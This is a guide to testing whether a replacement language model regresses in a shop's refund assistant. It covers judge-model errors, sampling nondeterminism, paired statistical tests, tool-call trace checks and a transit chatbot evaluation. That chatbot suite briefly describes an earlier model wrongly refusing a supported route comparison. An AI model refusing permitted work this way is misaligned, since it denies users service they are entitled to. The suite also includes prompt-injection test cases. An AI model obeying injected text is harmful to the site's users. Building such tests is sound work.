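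For example, someone on the shop's staff might pass 20 replies and then notice that the next one promises the refund by a particular date, which the shop can't guarantee. If they fail it, the earlier replies may need a second look. The staff can grade a first batch, write down the criteria that emerge, and then regrade every reply against them. When new criteria come from reading a candidate model's replies, the staff also have to apply them to the current model's replies.

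### How judge errors shrink a regression

The two pass rates from calibration also show how judge errors affect the suite's results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that amounts to this:

reported pass rate = (share of good replies × share of good replies the judge passes) + (share of bad replies × share of bad replies the judge passes)

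Suppose the judge passes 95% of good replies and 30% of bad ones. If 90% of the current model's replies are good, the reported pass rate is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 88.5%. If only 80% of a candidate's replies are good, the reported rate is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30, or 82%. The reported pass rate therefore falls by only 6.5 points when the share of good replies falls by 10.

| Good replies the judge passes | Bad replies the judge passes | 90% good appears as | 80% good appears as | Reported fall |
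|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 82% | 6.5 points |
| 80% | 5% | 72.5% | 65% | 7.5 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The reported fall is the true fall multiplied by the difference between the judge's two pass rates, which is 0.65 for the judge in the second row. If the shop rejected any candidate whose score fell by five points or more, a candidate with a true fall of seven points would pass with this judge, because the reported fall would be about 4.6. The judge in the third row reports much lower scores but shows more of the fall, so a harsh judge can be better than a lenient one for finding regressions.

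Developers can reverse the calculation. For the judge in the second row, they subtract 0.30 from the reported rate and divide by 0.65, which turns 88.5% back into 90% and 82% into 80%. This corrects the size of the fall but magnifies chance errors by the same factor, so a small regression is no easier to detect.

The correction also depends on how well the developers know the judge's two rates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and 30% of all answers pass. Estimating the true share of good answers to within about five percentage points takes roughly 200 labelled answers, even with unlimited test cases.

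### False flips

Judge errors affect individual cases more than the total. Suppose the 95% and 30% judge grades the whole refund suite, and the current model and A both answer 170 cases well. If the judge's errors on the two replies are unrelated, it will pass the current model's reply and fail A's in about eight of those cases. It will do the reverse in about eight others, so the totals will hardly change, but the developers will see about eight negative flips that never happened.

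The judge will also miss some real negative flips and would detect only about seven of A's ten. More than half of the negative flips in the results would then be false.

Staff can remove the false flips by reading both replies in each flipped case. To estimate how many real flips the judge missed, they also need to read a random sample of the cases in which both models passed. For a single decision based on 200 cases, they might prefer to grade all 400 replies themselves, which takes just under seven hours at a minute each. The judge saves more time when the developers run the suite every week.

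### When the judge makes different errors on each model

So far, the calculation has assumed that the judge is equally accurate on both models. If it isn't, the judge can rank the models in the wrong order. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, put it 12.7 points behind.

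The judge was poor at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones and considerably better with Qwen's. When a newer Gemma model was the judge, it made nearly the same mistake, putting Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points, so a judge's preference for its own family can't explain the result. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased Mistral's reported gap to 33 points in the wrong direction.

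In the refund suite, the judge's errors could instead hide a regression. Suppose the judge passes 95% of good replies from either model, but passes 30% of the current model's bad replies and 60% of A's, because A's mistakes sound more convincing. If the share of good replies fell from 90% to 80%, the reported pass rate would fall only from 88.5% to 88%.

The staff therefore need to label replies from both models, and the developers should calculate the judge's error rates separately for each. Fiedler had the most success with a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge to extend them. As an example of its simplest form, suppose staff label a random 50 of A's 200 replies and find that 80% are good. The judge passes 84% of the same 50 and 88% of the other 150. Its pass rate is four points higher on the unlabelled replies, so the estimate for A is 80% plus four points, or 84%.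 Fiedler's version gives the judge's part less weight when the judge is less accurate. In biology, this version correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 14 points. When a judge is that poor, it is better to rewrite the rubric or rely on people.

Promptfoo can also combine the votes of several judges, for example by requiring two out of three to pass a reply, which triples the grading cost. If three judges each passed 95% of good replies and 30% of bad ones, and their errors were unrelated, the majority would pass 99% of good replies and 22% of bad ones. Judges from the same company probably share some errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Promptfoo's examples use only OpenAI judges so that they run with a single API key, but its documentation suggests adding judges from other providers.

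### Keeping the judge fixed

The same judge has to grade both models, because two judges can report different pass rates for equally good replies. Suppose 90% of the current model's replies and 90% of A's are good. The old judge, which passes 95% of good replies and 30% of bad ones, passes 88.5% of the current model's replies. A stricter new judge, which passes 90% of good replies and 10% of bad ones, passes 82% of A's. The old judge produced the same 82% when the share of good replies really fell by ten points.

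The rubric and the judge's instructions have to stay the same too. Developers can change the judge by accident if they name the model under test in `defaultTest.provider`. Promptfoo also uses that model as the judge unless they have set one elsewhere, according to Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics*. Changing that line from the current model to the candidate then changes the judge as well, so each model grades its own answers. Setting the judge in `defaultTest.options.provider`, as the refund suite does, prevents this.

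The default judge depends on the machine's credentials and has changed over time. An old copy of Promptfoo's documentation lists GPT-4. *Model-graded metrics* now lists GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning on, as the built-in OpenAI judge, although *LLM Rubric* still lists GPT-5. A team that updates promptfoo may get a new judge without changing its own files. In the refund example, GPT-6 Sol is the current model, so if the team uses OpenAI credentials and doesn't choose a judge, GPT-6 Sol would grade its own replies against A's.

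For Google credentials, *LLM Rubric* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro. A suite that uses that model through the Gemini API may already have a different judge because of Google's automatic redirect. The judge can also change in Google's own evaluation service. According to Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics*, each metric uses its latest version unless the developer pins an older one, and newer versions can use a different judge model.

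### When the judge itself is retired

Pinning the judge to a model snapshot works only while the provider runs that snapshot. *LLM as a Judge* still recommends a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for production, although Anthropic has retired that model. Every judge check in a suite that uses it will now fail.

The shop should choose a replacement while the old judge still works. The human labels remain useful because they describe the replies rather than the judge. Fiedler notes that developers can run a new judge on the same labelled set without paying for new labels. They compare both judges' pass rates on good and bad replies and read the replies on which the judges disagree. If the new judge is more lenient, they may need to adjust the rubric and check it again on held-out examples.

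They then grade the saved replies from the current model and the candidate with the new judge, and compare only those scores. The old scores can stay in the records, but a chart that combines them with the new ones could show a change caused entirely by the judge. If the judge and the application's model are both due for retirement, it is easier to replace the judge first and set a new baseline before testing candidates.

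Even a pinned judge can start to grade differently before it is retired. Promptfoo recommends running the held-out labelled examples every week and investigating if the mean score moves by more than 0.1. For pass-or-fail verdicts, that is ten percentage points, so a shift as large as the 6.5-point fall in the earlier example would not reach the threshold. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the mean, such as when the judge passes more bad replies and fails more good ones. Comparing the verdicts reply by reply would reveal both changes.

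## Telling a regression from random variation

Candidate A passed four more of the refund assistant's 200 cases than the current model, and B passed ten fewer. A second run would probably give slightly different totals even with the same models, prompts and checks, because a model can answer the same message differently each time.

In an earlier example, 85% of messages always got a good reply, 5% never did, and 10% got a good reply only half the time. With that assumed mix, the current model would pass 180 of 200 cases on average. But 20 of the cases would each have an even chance of passing, so its score would fall between 176 and 184 in about 96% of runs. A's 184 is at the edge of that range. Two runs of the current model would also differ on about ten cases, so the developers would see about five negative flips from a model that had not changed.

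### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. The model might give "Unfortunately" a 60% chance of opening its reply to a late refund request, and "Thanks" a 30% chance. Each token depends on the ones before it, so two replies that open differently can end with different decisions.

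Anthropic's *Glossary* defines temperature as the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same request always produces the same reply.

A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

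The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which a program adds them can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines found that the order of the additions changes with the number of requests the server processes together, because the software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches. The token probabilities in a customer's reply therefore depend very slightly on how busy the provider is at that moment, and these small differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is more likely. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a graphics chip's many cores finish their work at unpredictable times, but when the researchers repeated one multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, they got exactly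 the same result each time.

The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes similar work on SGLang, another program for running models. A team that runs an open model on its own machines can use these methods, but the shop can't because it rents its models through an API.

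### The end of the temperature setting

Providers are now withdrawing the setting. Anthropic removed temperature in version 2026-10-21 of its API, along with `top_p` and `top_k`, which restrict the choice of tokens in other ways. A request that includes any of them returns an error. Earlier versions still accept them for older models, but for Claude 4.7 and later they accept only the default values. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, new releases of its programming libraries use the new API version by default, so a routine library update can break a test that sets the temperature to zero.

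OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the `temperature` setting unless they turn the model's reasoning off, which isn't possible with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers can turn reasoning off in the shop's current model, GPT-6 Sol, and in candidate A, GPT-6 Luna. But if customers will get answers written with reasoning on, a test with it off doesn't measure the quality of those answers. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* calls the setting deprecated and tells developers to delete it. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores any custom value. This is easier to miss than an error because a suite with `temperature: 0` in its file still runs and appears to use it.

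The judge's settings also need checking. The refund suite's judge is Claude Opus 5.5, and a leftover temperature line could make every call to it fail. Promptfoo would then mark every reply that needed the judge as failed.

Losing the temperature setting matters less than it might seem, because a test at temperature zero doesn't measure how often the shop's customers will get a good reply. If a model replies well to some message 60% of the time, that test will usually either pass on every run or fail on every run. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because that changes what the test measures.

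### Gates that block an unchanged model

Suppose a suite has 100 cases, the model passes each one 98% of the time, and the gate requires every case to pass. All 100 cases pass in only about 13% of runs (0.98¹⁰⁰), so the gate fails about 87% of the time even when nothing has changed. For the gate to pass 95% of the time, the model would have to pass each case 99.95% of the time. Developers with such a gate tend to rerun it until it passes, which also gives a worse model extra chances to pass.

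A gate on the pass rate is less strict, but the threshold should be somewhat below the model's usual score. With the mix of steady and unsteady cases described above, a gate set at 90% would block the unchanged current model in about 41% of runs, while one set at 87% would block it in about one run in 800.

### McNemar's test, step by step

To compare two models, the developers need to know whether chance alone could easily have produced the difference between them. Because both models answered the same cases, they can use a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. For candidate B, it works like this:

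1. Match the two models' results case by case.
2. Set aside the cases that both models pass or both fail. This leaves 18 flips, of which 14 are losses and four are gains.
3. Assume that B is really neither better nor worse, so that each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss.
4. Calculate how often 18 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4, in either direction. This is the p-value.

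There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible sequences of 18 tosses, and 4,048 of them contain four heads or fewer. Doubling that to cover both directions gives

p = 2 × 4,048 ÷ 262,144 ≈ 0.03

In a spreadsheet, the formula for p is `=2*BINOM.DIST(4,18,0.5,TRUE)`. For A, with 10 losses and 14 gains, p is about 0.54. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time, so A's lead of four cases is very weak evidence that it is better.

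By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. B's result only just meets that standard. If one flip had gone the other way, the split would have been 13 to 5 and p would have been about 0.10. The developers should therefore correct any flips caused by the judge's mistakes before they run the test. A p-value of 0.03 means that a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time if B were as good as the current model, not that there is a 3% chance that B is as good.

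The test can't reach significance with very few flips. Five losses and no gains give a p-value of about 0.06, and six losses and no gains give 0.03.

### Why pairing helps

A developer who had only the totals, 180 and 170, might use a standard test for two unrelated samples. This test gives a p-value of about 0.13 for B, so the regression no longer looks significant.

The test for unrelated samples allows for the possibility that one model got easier messages, which could not have happened here because both models answered the same 200. The 166 cases that both pass and the 16 that both fail mostly reflect how easy or hard the messages are, and pairing removes them from the comparison. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves a result, is about 3.3 percentage points for the difference between unrelated samples of this size and 2.1 points for the paired difference. Without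 pairing, the shop would need about 2.5 times as many cases to measure the difference as precisely.

Pairing helps more when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. Miller reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' results on popular benchmarks. The correlation between B's results and the current model's is about 0.6.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Before running a comparison, the developers can estimate how many cases they need to have a good chance of detecting a given loss. This chance is the test's power, and 80% is a common target. If f is the share of cases that flip in either direction and d is the net loss, the number of cases is approximately

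n = (1.96 × √f + 0.84 × √(f − d²))² ÷ d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. B flips 9% of cases (0.09) and has a net loss of five points (0.05), so the formula gives about 280 cases. A net loss of two points at the same flip rate would require about 1,760. The exact McNemar's test is a little stricter than this approximation, so it needs somewhat more cases.

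| Share of cases that flip | To detect a 5-point loss | To detect a 3-point loss | To detect a 2-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 430 | 980 |
| 9% | 280 | 780 | 1,760 |
| 20% | 630 | 1,740 | 3,920 |

With 200 cases, the refund suite can reliably detect a net loss of about six points when 9% of cases flip. If a candidate is really five points worse, the suite will miss the loss about a third of the time. B's loss reached significance partly through luck.

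Halving the loss that the shop wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of test cases it needs. A small team can't write 1,760 good refund cases in a 60-day notice period, so it has to either reduce the number of chance flips or accept that it won't detect small losses in advance.

### What a perfect score leaves open

A candidate that passes all 30 of the cases about requests made after 30 days could still have a true failure rate as high as about 10% on such requests. A model that failed one request in ten would have a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of passing 30 in a row. As a quick rule, after n cases with no failures, the upper limit of the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence.

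For the ten critical cases, which concern other customers' details, the upper limit on the failure rate is 26%. Passing all ten is therefore only weak evidence that the model will protect customers' details in general. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the shop would need to test about 3,000 different requests without a failure.

The usual formula for a confidence interval breaks down in these cases. It takes the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and for 30 passes out of 30 the standard error is zero, as if the model could never fail. The formula is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which Miller's guide also relies on, and it works well for benchmarks with thousands of questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025), Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova found that its intervals were too narrow on small test sets,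 which made scores look more certain than they were.

For the current model's 23 passes out of 25 on damaged goods, the usual formula gives an interval from 81% to 103%, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which many statistics programs include, runs from 75% to 98%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend simple Bayesian intervals, which start from a range of plausible pass rates and update it with the results. Either method is better than the usual formula for most slices in the refund suite.

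### What repeats add

Running every case several times shows which cases are unsteady. It also makes the average score more precise, but only up to a point. Miller separates the two sources of variation:

variance of the average score = (variance between cases + average variance within a case ÷ number of repeats) ÷ number of cases

Repeating each case reduces only the error from variation between runs of the same case, not the error from which messages the suite happens to include. For the current model and the mix of cases described earlier, one run of 200 cases gives a standard error of 2.1 points, and five runs reduce it to 1.9. If the shop used the same 1,000 calls on 1,000 different messages, the standard error would fall to 0.9.

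Repeated runs help much more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the variance between cases. If a candidate were identical to the current model, their scores would typically differ by 1.6 points by chance with one run of each, and by 0.7 points with five. Five runs each of the current model and A would cost less than $7, plus the cost of the judge, so the shop may as well do them, with promptfoo's cache turned off.

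Developers sometimes mistakenly count each repeat as a new case. If B gave identical results in five runs, its 14 losses and four gains would become 70 and 20, and p would drop from 0.03 to less than one in a million, even though the repeats added no new messages. Developers should instead calculate each model's pass rate on each case and run a paired test on the 200 differences.

A few repeats are also not enough to judge a single case. If a model passes a case five times out of five and its replacement passes it once out of five, p is just under 0.05. If the replacement passes it twice, p is about 0.17. Xu and Wu needed 50 attempts per question to identify which questions had become reliably worse.

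If all ten critical cases pass in each of 30 runs, the average failure rate on those ten messages is probably below 1%. Those 300 attempts would not show what happens when a customer words the request differently.

### Related cases

The calculations so far assume that the cases' results are independent. This is untrue if the developers make several cases from the same message, such as a late request with five different order dates, because a candidate that misreads the message will probably fail all five.

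Suppose the 200 cases came from 40 messages with five variants each, and results for variants of the same message had a correlation of 0.5. The suite would carry about as much information as 67 independent cases. Miller describes how to calculate standard errors for grouped questions, which are common in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. On some popular benchmarks, these standard errors were more than three times as large as the uncorrected ones.

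A simple precaution is to count messages rather than cases. If B's 14 losses came from only four messages and its four gains from three others, the comparison is four against three, and there is no evidence of a regression.

### False alarms from checking many slices

The refund suite has nine slices. If the developers tested each separately at the 0.05 standard, and each test had a full 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm.

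McNemar's exact test raises fewer false alarms than that in small slices, because it can't reach significance with only a few flips. Judging slices by eye is riskier. If A's 24 flips were pure chance and fell in eight of the slices, three in each, there would be about a 66% chance that at least one slice had three losses and no gains.

The apparent regression in the damaged-goods slice, where A breaks six cases and repairs one, is therefore less certain than it looks. Its p-value is about 0.13 even before correcting for the other eight slices. The usual Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of slices, so a slice would need a p-value below 0.006, which would take nine losses and no gains. That threshold limits false alarms but would miss nearly every real regression in a slice of 25 cases.

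Treating a bad slice as a lead is more useful. The developers can read the six replies, and if A made the same mistake about photographs in all of them, that is better evidence than the p-value. They can then collect new damaged-goods messages and test only those. If A's loss in this slice is as large as it seems, about 50 new cases would give 80% power to detect it. But the developers picked the slice because it looked bad, so the true loss is probably smaller and they should plan for more cases.

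### Two published reruns

Scores can change a lot between runs even when the model's name stays the same. The published weekly results for HolmesGPT (2026), a program that uses AI models to troubleshoot cloud software, come from a small regression suite that is run once per model. GPT-5.3 Codex passed six of 16 cases (38%) on 15 March and 12 of 17 (71%) on 26 April.

The two totals cover slightly different suites because the April run added one case and apparently renumbered another. Of the 15 cases with unchanged names, five changed from fail to pass and one from pass to fail, which gives a p-value of about 0.22. Chance is a reasonable explanation for these changes, judging only by passes and failures.

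The running times suggest that something else changed. Seven of the ten failures in March ended in under seven seconds. In April, the model spent at least ten seconds on each of those seven tasks, counting the renumbered one, and passed four of them. It looks as if the model, or the software connecting it to HolmesGPT, was stopping early in March. Other parts of the system changed as well. For example, DeepSeek R1's average time per case fell from 304 seconds to 48. The judge, GPT-4.1, was the same in both runs. The results do not identify the cause, so they don't show that the model itself improved.

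Of the 150 matched results for all ten models, 27 changed, with 15 gains and 12 losses. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81% in March and 82% in April, but four of its 15 matched results flipped. Qwen Next 80B Instruct fell the most, from 12 of 16 to 8 of 17, with six losses and one gain on the matched cases. Even that change is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). A single run of 16 cases can reveal little except a very large drop in quality.

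The developer jalemieux tested whether a newer version of the software that runs Gemma 4 26B would affect the model's answers. Using a laptop and the same model weights, jalemieux ran 24 tasks on 3 April 2026 and repeated them on 9 April. The model completed all 24 tasks in the first run and 23 in the second, and the two results were interchangeable on 19 tasks.

The lost task was to count the tests in a project, which had 202. In the first run the model answered 3, which counted as completing the task, and in the second it used up its eight permitted actions without answering. The score fell by one although the model had failed both times. Jalemieux attributed the drop to chance and suspected that ten runs would give a spread of results.

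The tests had changed more than the model. Jalemieux had rewritten two of the tasks between the runs. One originally asked for a project's most important design decisions, and the model answered from general knowledge without reading much of the code. The new version named three files to read, and the model gave a well-grounded answer. The test folder also contained new files, which changed the right answer to another task. Without a record of these changes, a reader could have mistaken their effects for those of the new software.

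### No significant loss is not evidence of no loss

Finding no significant loss is not enough reason to switch models, because the weaker the test, the more likely it is to miss a real regression. If a candidate loses two cases out of 30 and gains two, p is 1, the least significant result possible. But a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 13, so the suite is too small to rule out a regression.

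A non-inferiority test avoids this problem. Before seeing any results, the team sets a margin, the largest loss in quality it would accept. It then switches only if every value in the confidence interval is better than that loss. A small suite gives a wide interval, so having too little evidence makes a switch less likely.

For a paired comparison, the 95% interval is approximately

difference ± 1.96 × √((f − difference²) ÷ n)

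Candidate A scores two points higher than the current model, and its pass/fail result differs on 12% of the 200 cases, so its interval runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 6.8. A passes with a margin of three points but fails with a margin of two, despite its higher score. B's interval runs from a loss of 9.1 points to a loss of 0.9, so it fails with either margin. A's pass applies only to the suite as a whole, so A could still be worse on the damaged-goods cases.

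A passed the three-point test with only 200 cases because it happened to score higher. If A and the current model were equally good and 12% of cases flipped, the shop would need about 1,050 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that A was no more than three points worse.

The margin should reflect what a loss in quality would cost. Switching from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6 Luna would save the shop about $570 a month. At $3 for each extra staff reply, that saving would disappear if 190 more of the shop's 100,000 monthly messages went wrong, a loss of 0.19 percentage points. Even if the two models were equally good, the shop would need about 260,000 test cases to rule out a loss that small, which is more than two months of customer messages.

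## Applications that call tools or hold conversations

So far the refund assistant has only written replies. Suppose the shop now gives it two tools: `find_order`, which looks up an order, and `issue_refund`, which pays money back. To use a tool, the model writes a request with the tool's name and arguments, such as an order number and an amount of $40. The shop's software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then writes another request or a reply to the customer.

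When a model can call tools, a reply such as "We've refunded your $40" may not match what happened in the payment system. The model could have refunded $400, chosen the wrong order, sent the request twice or never called the tool at all. A check that looks for "$40" in the reply would pass in all of these cases. A log without errors doesn't prove much either. Vercel's *Agents are users, so your software needs evals* describes an AI agent (a program in which a model chooses its own steps) that orders a hot latte for somebody who asked for an iced one. The order goes through, so the log shows no errors.

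Conversations cause a similar problem. If a customer asks for a refund on a kettle and then writes "and the lamp?", the second message makes sense only with the first. A candidate model may handle single messages well but fail to connect one message to the next.

### Checking the steps of a run

Promptfoo can check the steps a model took to reach its answer if the application records them in a log called a trace. *Evaluating Codex CLI Agents with Promptfoo* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how tests of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can check the tools it called, the files it read and the commands it ran, as well as its final output. The table lists Promptfoo's main checks on a trace, with a fault that each could catch in the refund assistant.

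| Check | What it examines | Fault it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| `trajectory:tool-used` | Which tools the model called | It promises a refund but never calls `issue_refund` |
| `trajectory:tool-args-match` | The arguments of the calls | It refunds $400 instead of $40 |
| `trajectory:tool-sequence` | The order of the calls | It issues the refund before looking up the order |
| `trajectory:step-count` | The number of steps of a given type or name | It issues the same refund twice |
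| `trajectory:goal-success` | Whether the run achieved its goal, according to a model judge | It refunds a customer who wanted an exchange |

Code can decide the first four, but the last one needs a model judge.

Putting `not-` in front of a check's name reverses it. For an order placed 60 days ago, the developers can require that the model never call `issue_refund`. They should also require a call to `find_order` in the same case, so an empty trace can't pass.

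Another check, `tool-call-f1`, gives partial credit for the choice of tools. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's calls that were expected, with recall, the share of expected calls that the model made:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the case expects `find_order` and `issue_refund`, and the model also calls a third tool, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is 0.8. If it calls only `find_order`, its F1 score is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.6, that second run would pass without refunding the customer, because F1 weights every tool equally. Checking for the refund separately is safer.

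Tests of a whole task need several model calls, so they cost more and take longer. Vercel recommends choosing the simplest type of test that can catch the fault. One model call is enough to test whether the model looks up the order first, because that is a single decision, but checking that the right customer ends up with the right amount requires running the whole task.

### When the expected route is too strict

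To handle a refund, the current model might search for the customer, list that customer's orders, open one and then issue the refund. If the customer's message includes the order number, candidate A might use it to open the order directly. A check that requires the current model's exact sequence would fail A for skipping two unnecessary steps. If this happened in 50 cases, the developers would see up to 50 negative flips that were really improvements. The same problem arises when a team uses the current model's replies as the answer key.

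Most test tools offer some choice in how strict to be. The *Trajectory Evaluator* in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, includes helpers for three kinds of matching. Exact matching allows only the expected calls in the expected order, in-order matching also accepts extra calls in between, and any-order matching requires only that all the expected calls occur.

Requiring tool calls in an exact sequence makes sense when the sequence itself is a rule. For example, the assistant must look up an order before refunding it, and it must confirm a customer's identity before revealing an address. When two lookups are independent, such as those for the kettle's price and the lamp's price, the test should accept either sequence.

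The developers can often avoid the question by checking the end state. After the run, the payment system should contain one refund of $40 for the right order. This check accepts any sequence of calls that produces that result, including one the developers didn't anticipate. However, a model could read another customer's record before issuing the correct refund, and the end state would not reveal it. The refund suite therefore needs the end-state check, a ban on certain calls, and the few rules about the sequence of calls that matter to the shop.

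### Fixed test data in place of live systems

Running these tests on the shop's live systems would issue real refunds. The results would also change over time, because orders get older and stock runs out. Developers therefore replace the live systems with a fixture, a fixed set of invented data, so that the same request always gets the same answer.

Tests of applications that call tools should replace the tools but not the model. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* notes that many behaviours, such as which tool an agent decides to call, appear only with a real model. According to Promptfoo's *Simulated User*, Promptfoo can connect each tool to a mock function, a small piece of code that stands in for the real tool.

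A careless mock can hide the errors the test is supposed to find. If the mock `find_order` returns the kettle order for any number, a model that copies the number wrongly will still pass. The mock should return "not found" for every number outside the fixture. It also needs to support reasonable requests that the current model never makes. Otherwise, a candidate that searches by email address will fail because of a gap in the test data.

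Well-chosen data can show why a model failed. In Vercel's example, a customer wants a large iced latte by 9:00 for less than $8, including the tip. One café's ice machine is broken, another's $7.50 latte costs $9.27 after tax and tip, and a third can't have the drink ready until 9:20. Each wrong choice breaks a different requirement, so the developers can tell from the order what the agent overlooked.

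### Tests with more than one message

The simplest way to test a follow-up message is to write the earlier part of the conversation into the test case. Promptfoo's *Chat conversations / threads* shows how several cases can share one fixed history and each add a different question. Both models then continue from the same conversation, so the comparison is fair, but the test covers only the next reply. If the history came from the current model, the candidate also has to continue a conversation it might have handled differently.

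Promptfoo can instead build the history during the test. If the template includes the `_conversation` variable, each new question follows the model's own earlier answers. An early mistake can then cause later turns to fail, as it would with a real customer, so the developers should treat three failures in one conversation as related. Promptfoo also runs these tests one at a time, which makes a large suite slower.

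Test cases in the same conversation need the same `conversationId`. Without any IDs, all the cases for one model and prompt share one history. A test about a lamp might then begin with another customer's complaint about a kettle, and the model could fail because of a mistake in the test file.

A third method has a model play the customer. The developers describe the customer, and promptfoo passes messages between the simulated customer and the agent until the customer ends the conversation or the conversation reaches a limit, which is ten turns by default. One of Promptfoo's examples is a frustrated customer whose package went to the wrong address and who wants a refund but would accept store credit if the agent offered it. Questions written in advance couldn't easily test this, because the customer's next message depends on what the agent offers.

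The drawback is that the two models no longer respond to the same conversation. The simulated customer may be more patient in one run than in another, adding chance variation to the comparison. A may also reach the turn limit before issuing the refund if it asks one more question than the current model. By default, a model hosted by Promptfoo writes the customer's messages, so a change to that model could also shift the results between November and January.

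Developers can start a simulated conversation partway through, which is useful for reproducing a complaint. The turn limit then counts only the new turns.

### A transit chatbot tested on 18 turns

In November 2026, the developer Kuan Butts set out to test whether a cheaper open-weight model could replace Gemini in a chatbot about AC Transit, a bus operator in the San Francisco Bay Area. Visitors ask how bus routes perform. The model chooses from a small set of read-only tools, and the website displays a short answer, the dates it covers and sometimes a map, chart or table. *Building an eval harness for model selection and regression monitoring* (Butts, 2026) describes a custom test program rather than a promptfoo suite, but most of its checks have close equivalents in promptfoo.

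The suite has 16 scenarios with 18 turns in total. Butts drew some from typical questions that came up while building and using the chatbot, such as which hours have the most dropped trips. Others test the product's limits, including off-topic questions and prompt injection, in which a message tries to override the developer's instructions. The rest came from real failures, such as when an early version using Google's open model Gemma refused to compare routes over four weeks, although the tools could supply the data.

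Butts used Gemini's conversations as a starting point for the expected results. Butts extracted patterns from them, such as the required tool and dates, then decided by hand whether each pattern described what the product should do. Gemini could therefore fail the resulting tests, though tests that start from one model's behaviour may still favour that model.

The four-week comparison became a regression case. The visitor asks which routes had the most dropped trips, which got worse and which got better. The model has to call a ranking tool twice, once for the routes that worsened and once for those that improved, and produce three charts and three tables. In the invented data, Route 1T has the most dropped trips, with 180. Dropped trips rise from 20 to 45 on Route 210 and fall from 50 to 20 on Route 6. A model could not know these numbers from its training or guess them, so any that appear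 in the answer almost certainly came from the tools.

The check on the text could pass a wrong answer. It requires "210", "45", "6" and "50" among other terms, and an answer that called Route 6 worse and Route 210 better could contain them all. If the check is a plain text search, "6" would also match the year 2026. The same case forbids "cannot", "can't" and "impossible" to catch refusals, but this would also fail a good answer that added "the data can't explain why".

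Each turn receives a score with five parts:

| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| The right tools in the right order | 40% |
| The right arguments and dates | 25% |
| Required and forbidden terms in the answer | 20% |
| Required maps, charts and tables | 10% |
| Efficiency, including the limit on calls | 5% |

A turn must satisfy all five parts to pass, so the weights affect only the diagnostic score. A model that left out a required chart on every turn could average 90% or more on that score and still have a pass rate of zero. Butts could then see from the score that the model chose its tools well and that the problem was in the display.

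Butts calculates one pass rate for all turns and another for critical turns, which test behaviour the chatbot must not lose, such as working out relative dates, refusing prompt injections and remembering the context of a follow-up question. The critical turns cover a broad range of behaviour, and Butts sets a minimum pass rate for them. The shop's rule is stricter, since failing any one of its ten critical cases is reason enough not to switch.

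One scenario tests memory across three turns. The visitor asks how Route 1T is performing, then asks "What about last month?", and then requests dropped trips by day and hour. On the second turn, the model has to keep the route and convert "last month" into exact dates. On the third, it has to query the right tool with the same route and dates and produce both a bar chart and a heatmap. The program scores each turn separately, so a good first answer doesn't raise the score of a bad third one.

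The tests use the chatbot's real code and replace only its access to data. They also copy the tool descriptions directly from the live service's code, so the next test automatically includes any change to a tool. This prevents a common problem with fixtures, mock tools that stay the same when the real ones change. Butts starts the tests by hand as needed because every run costs money.

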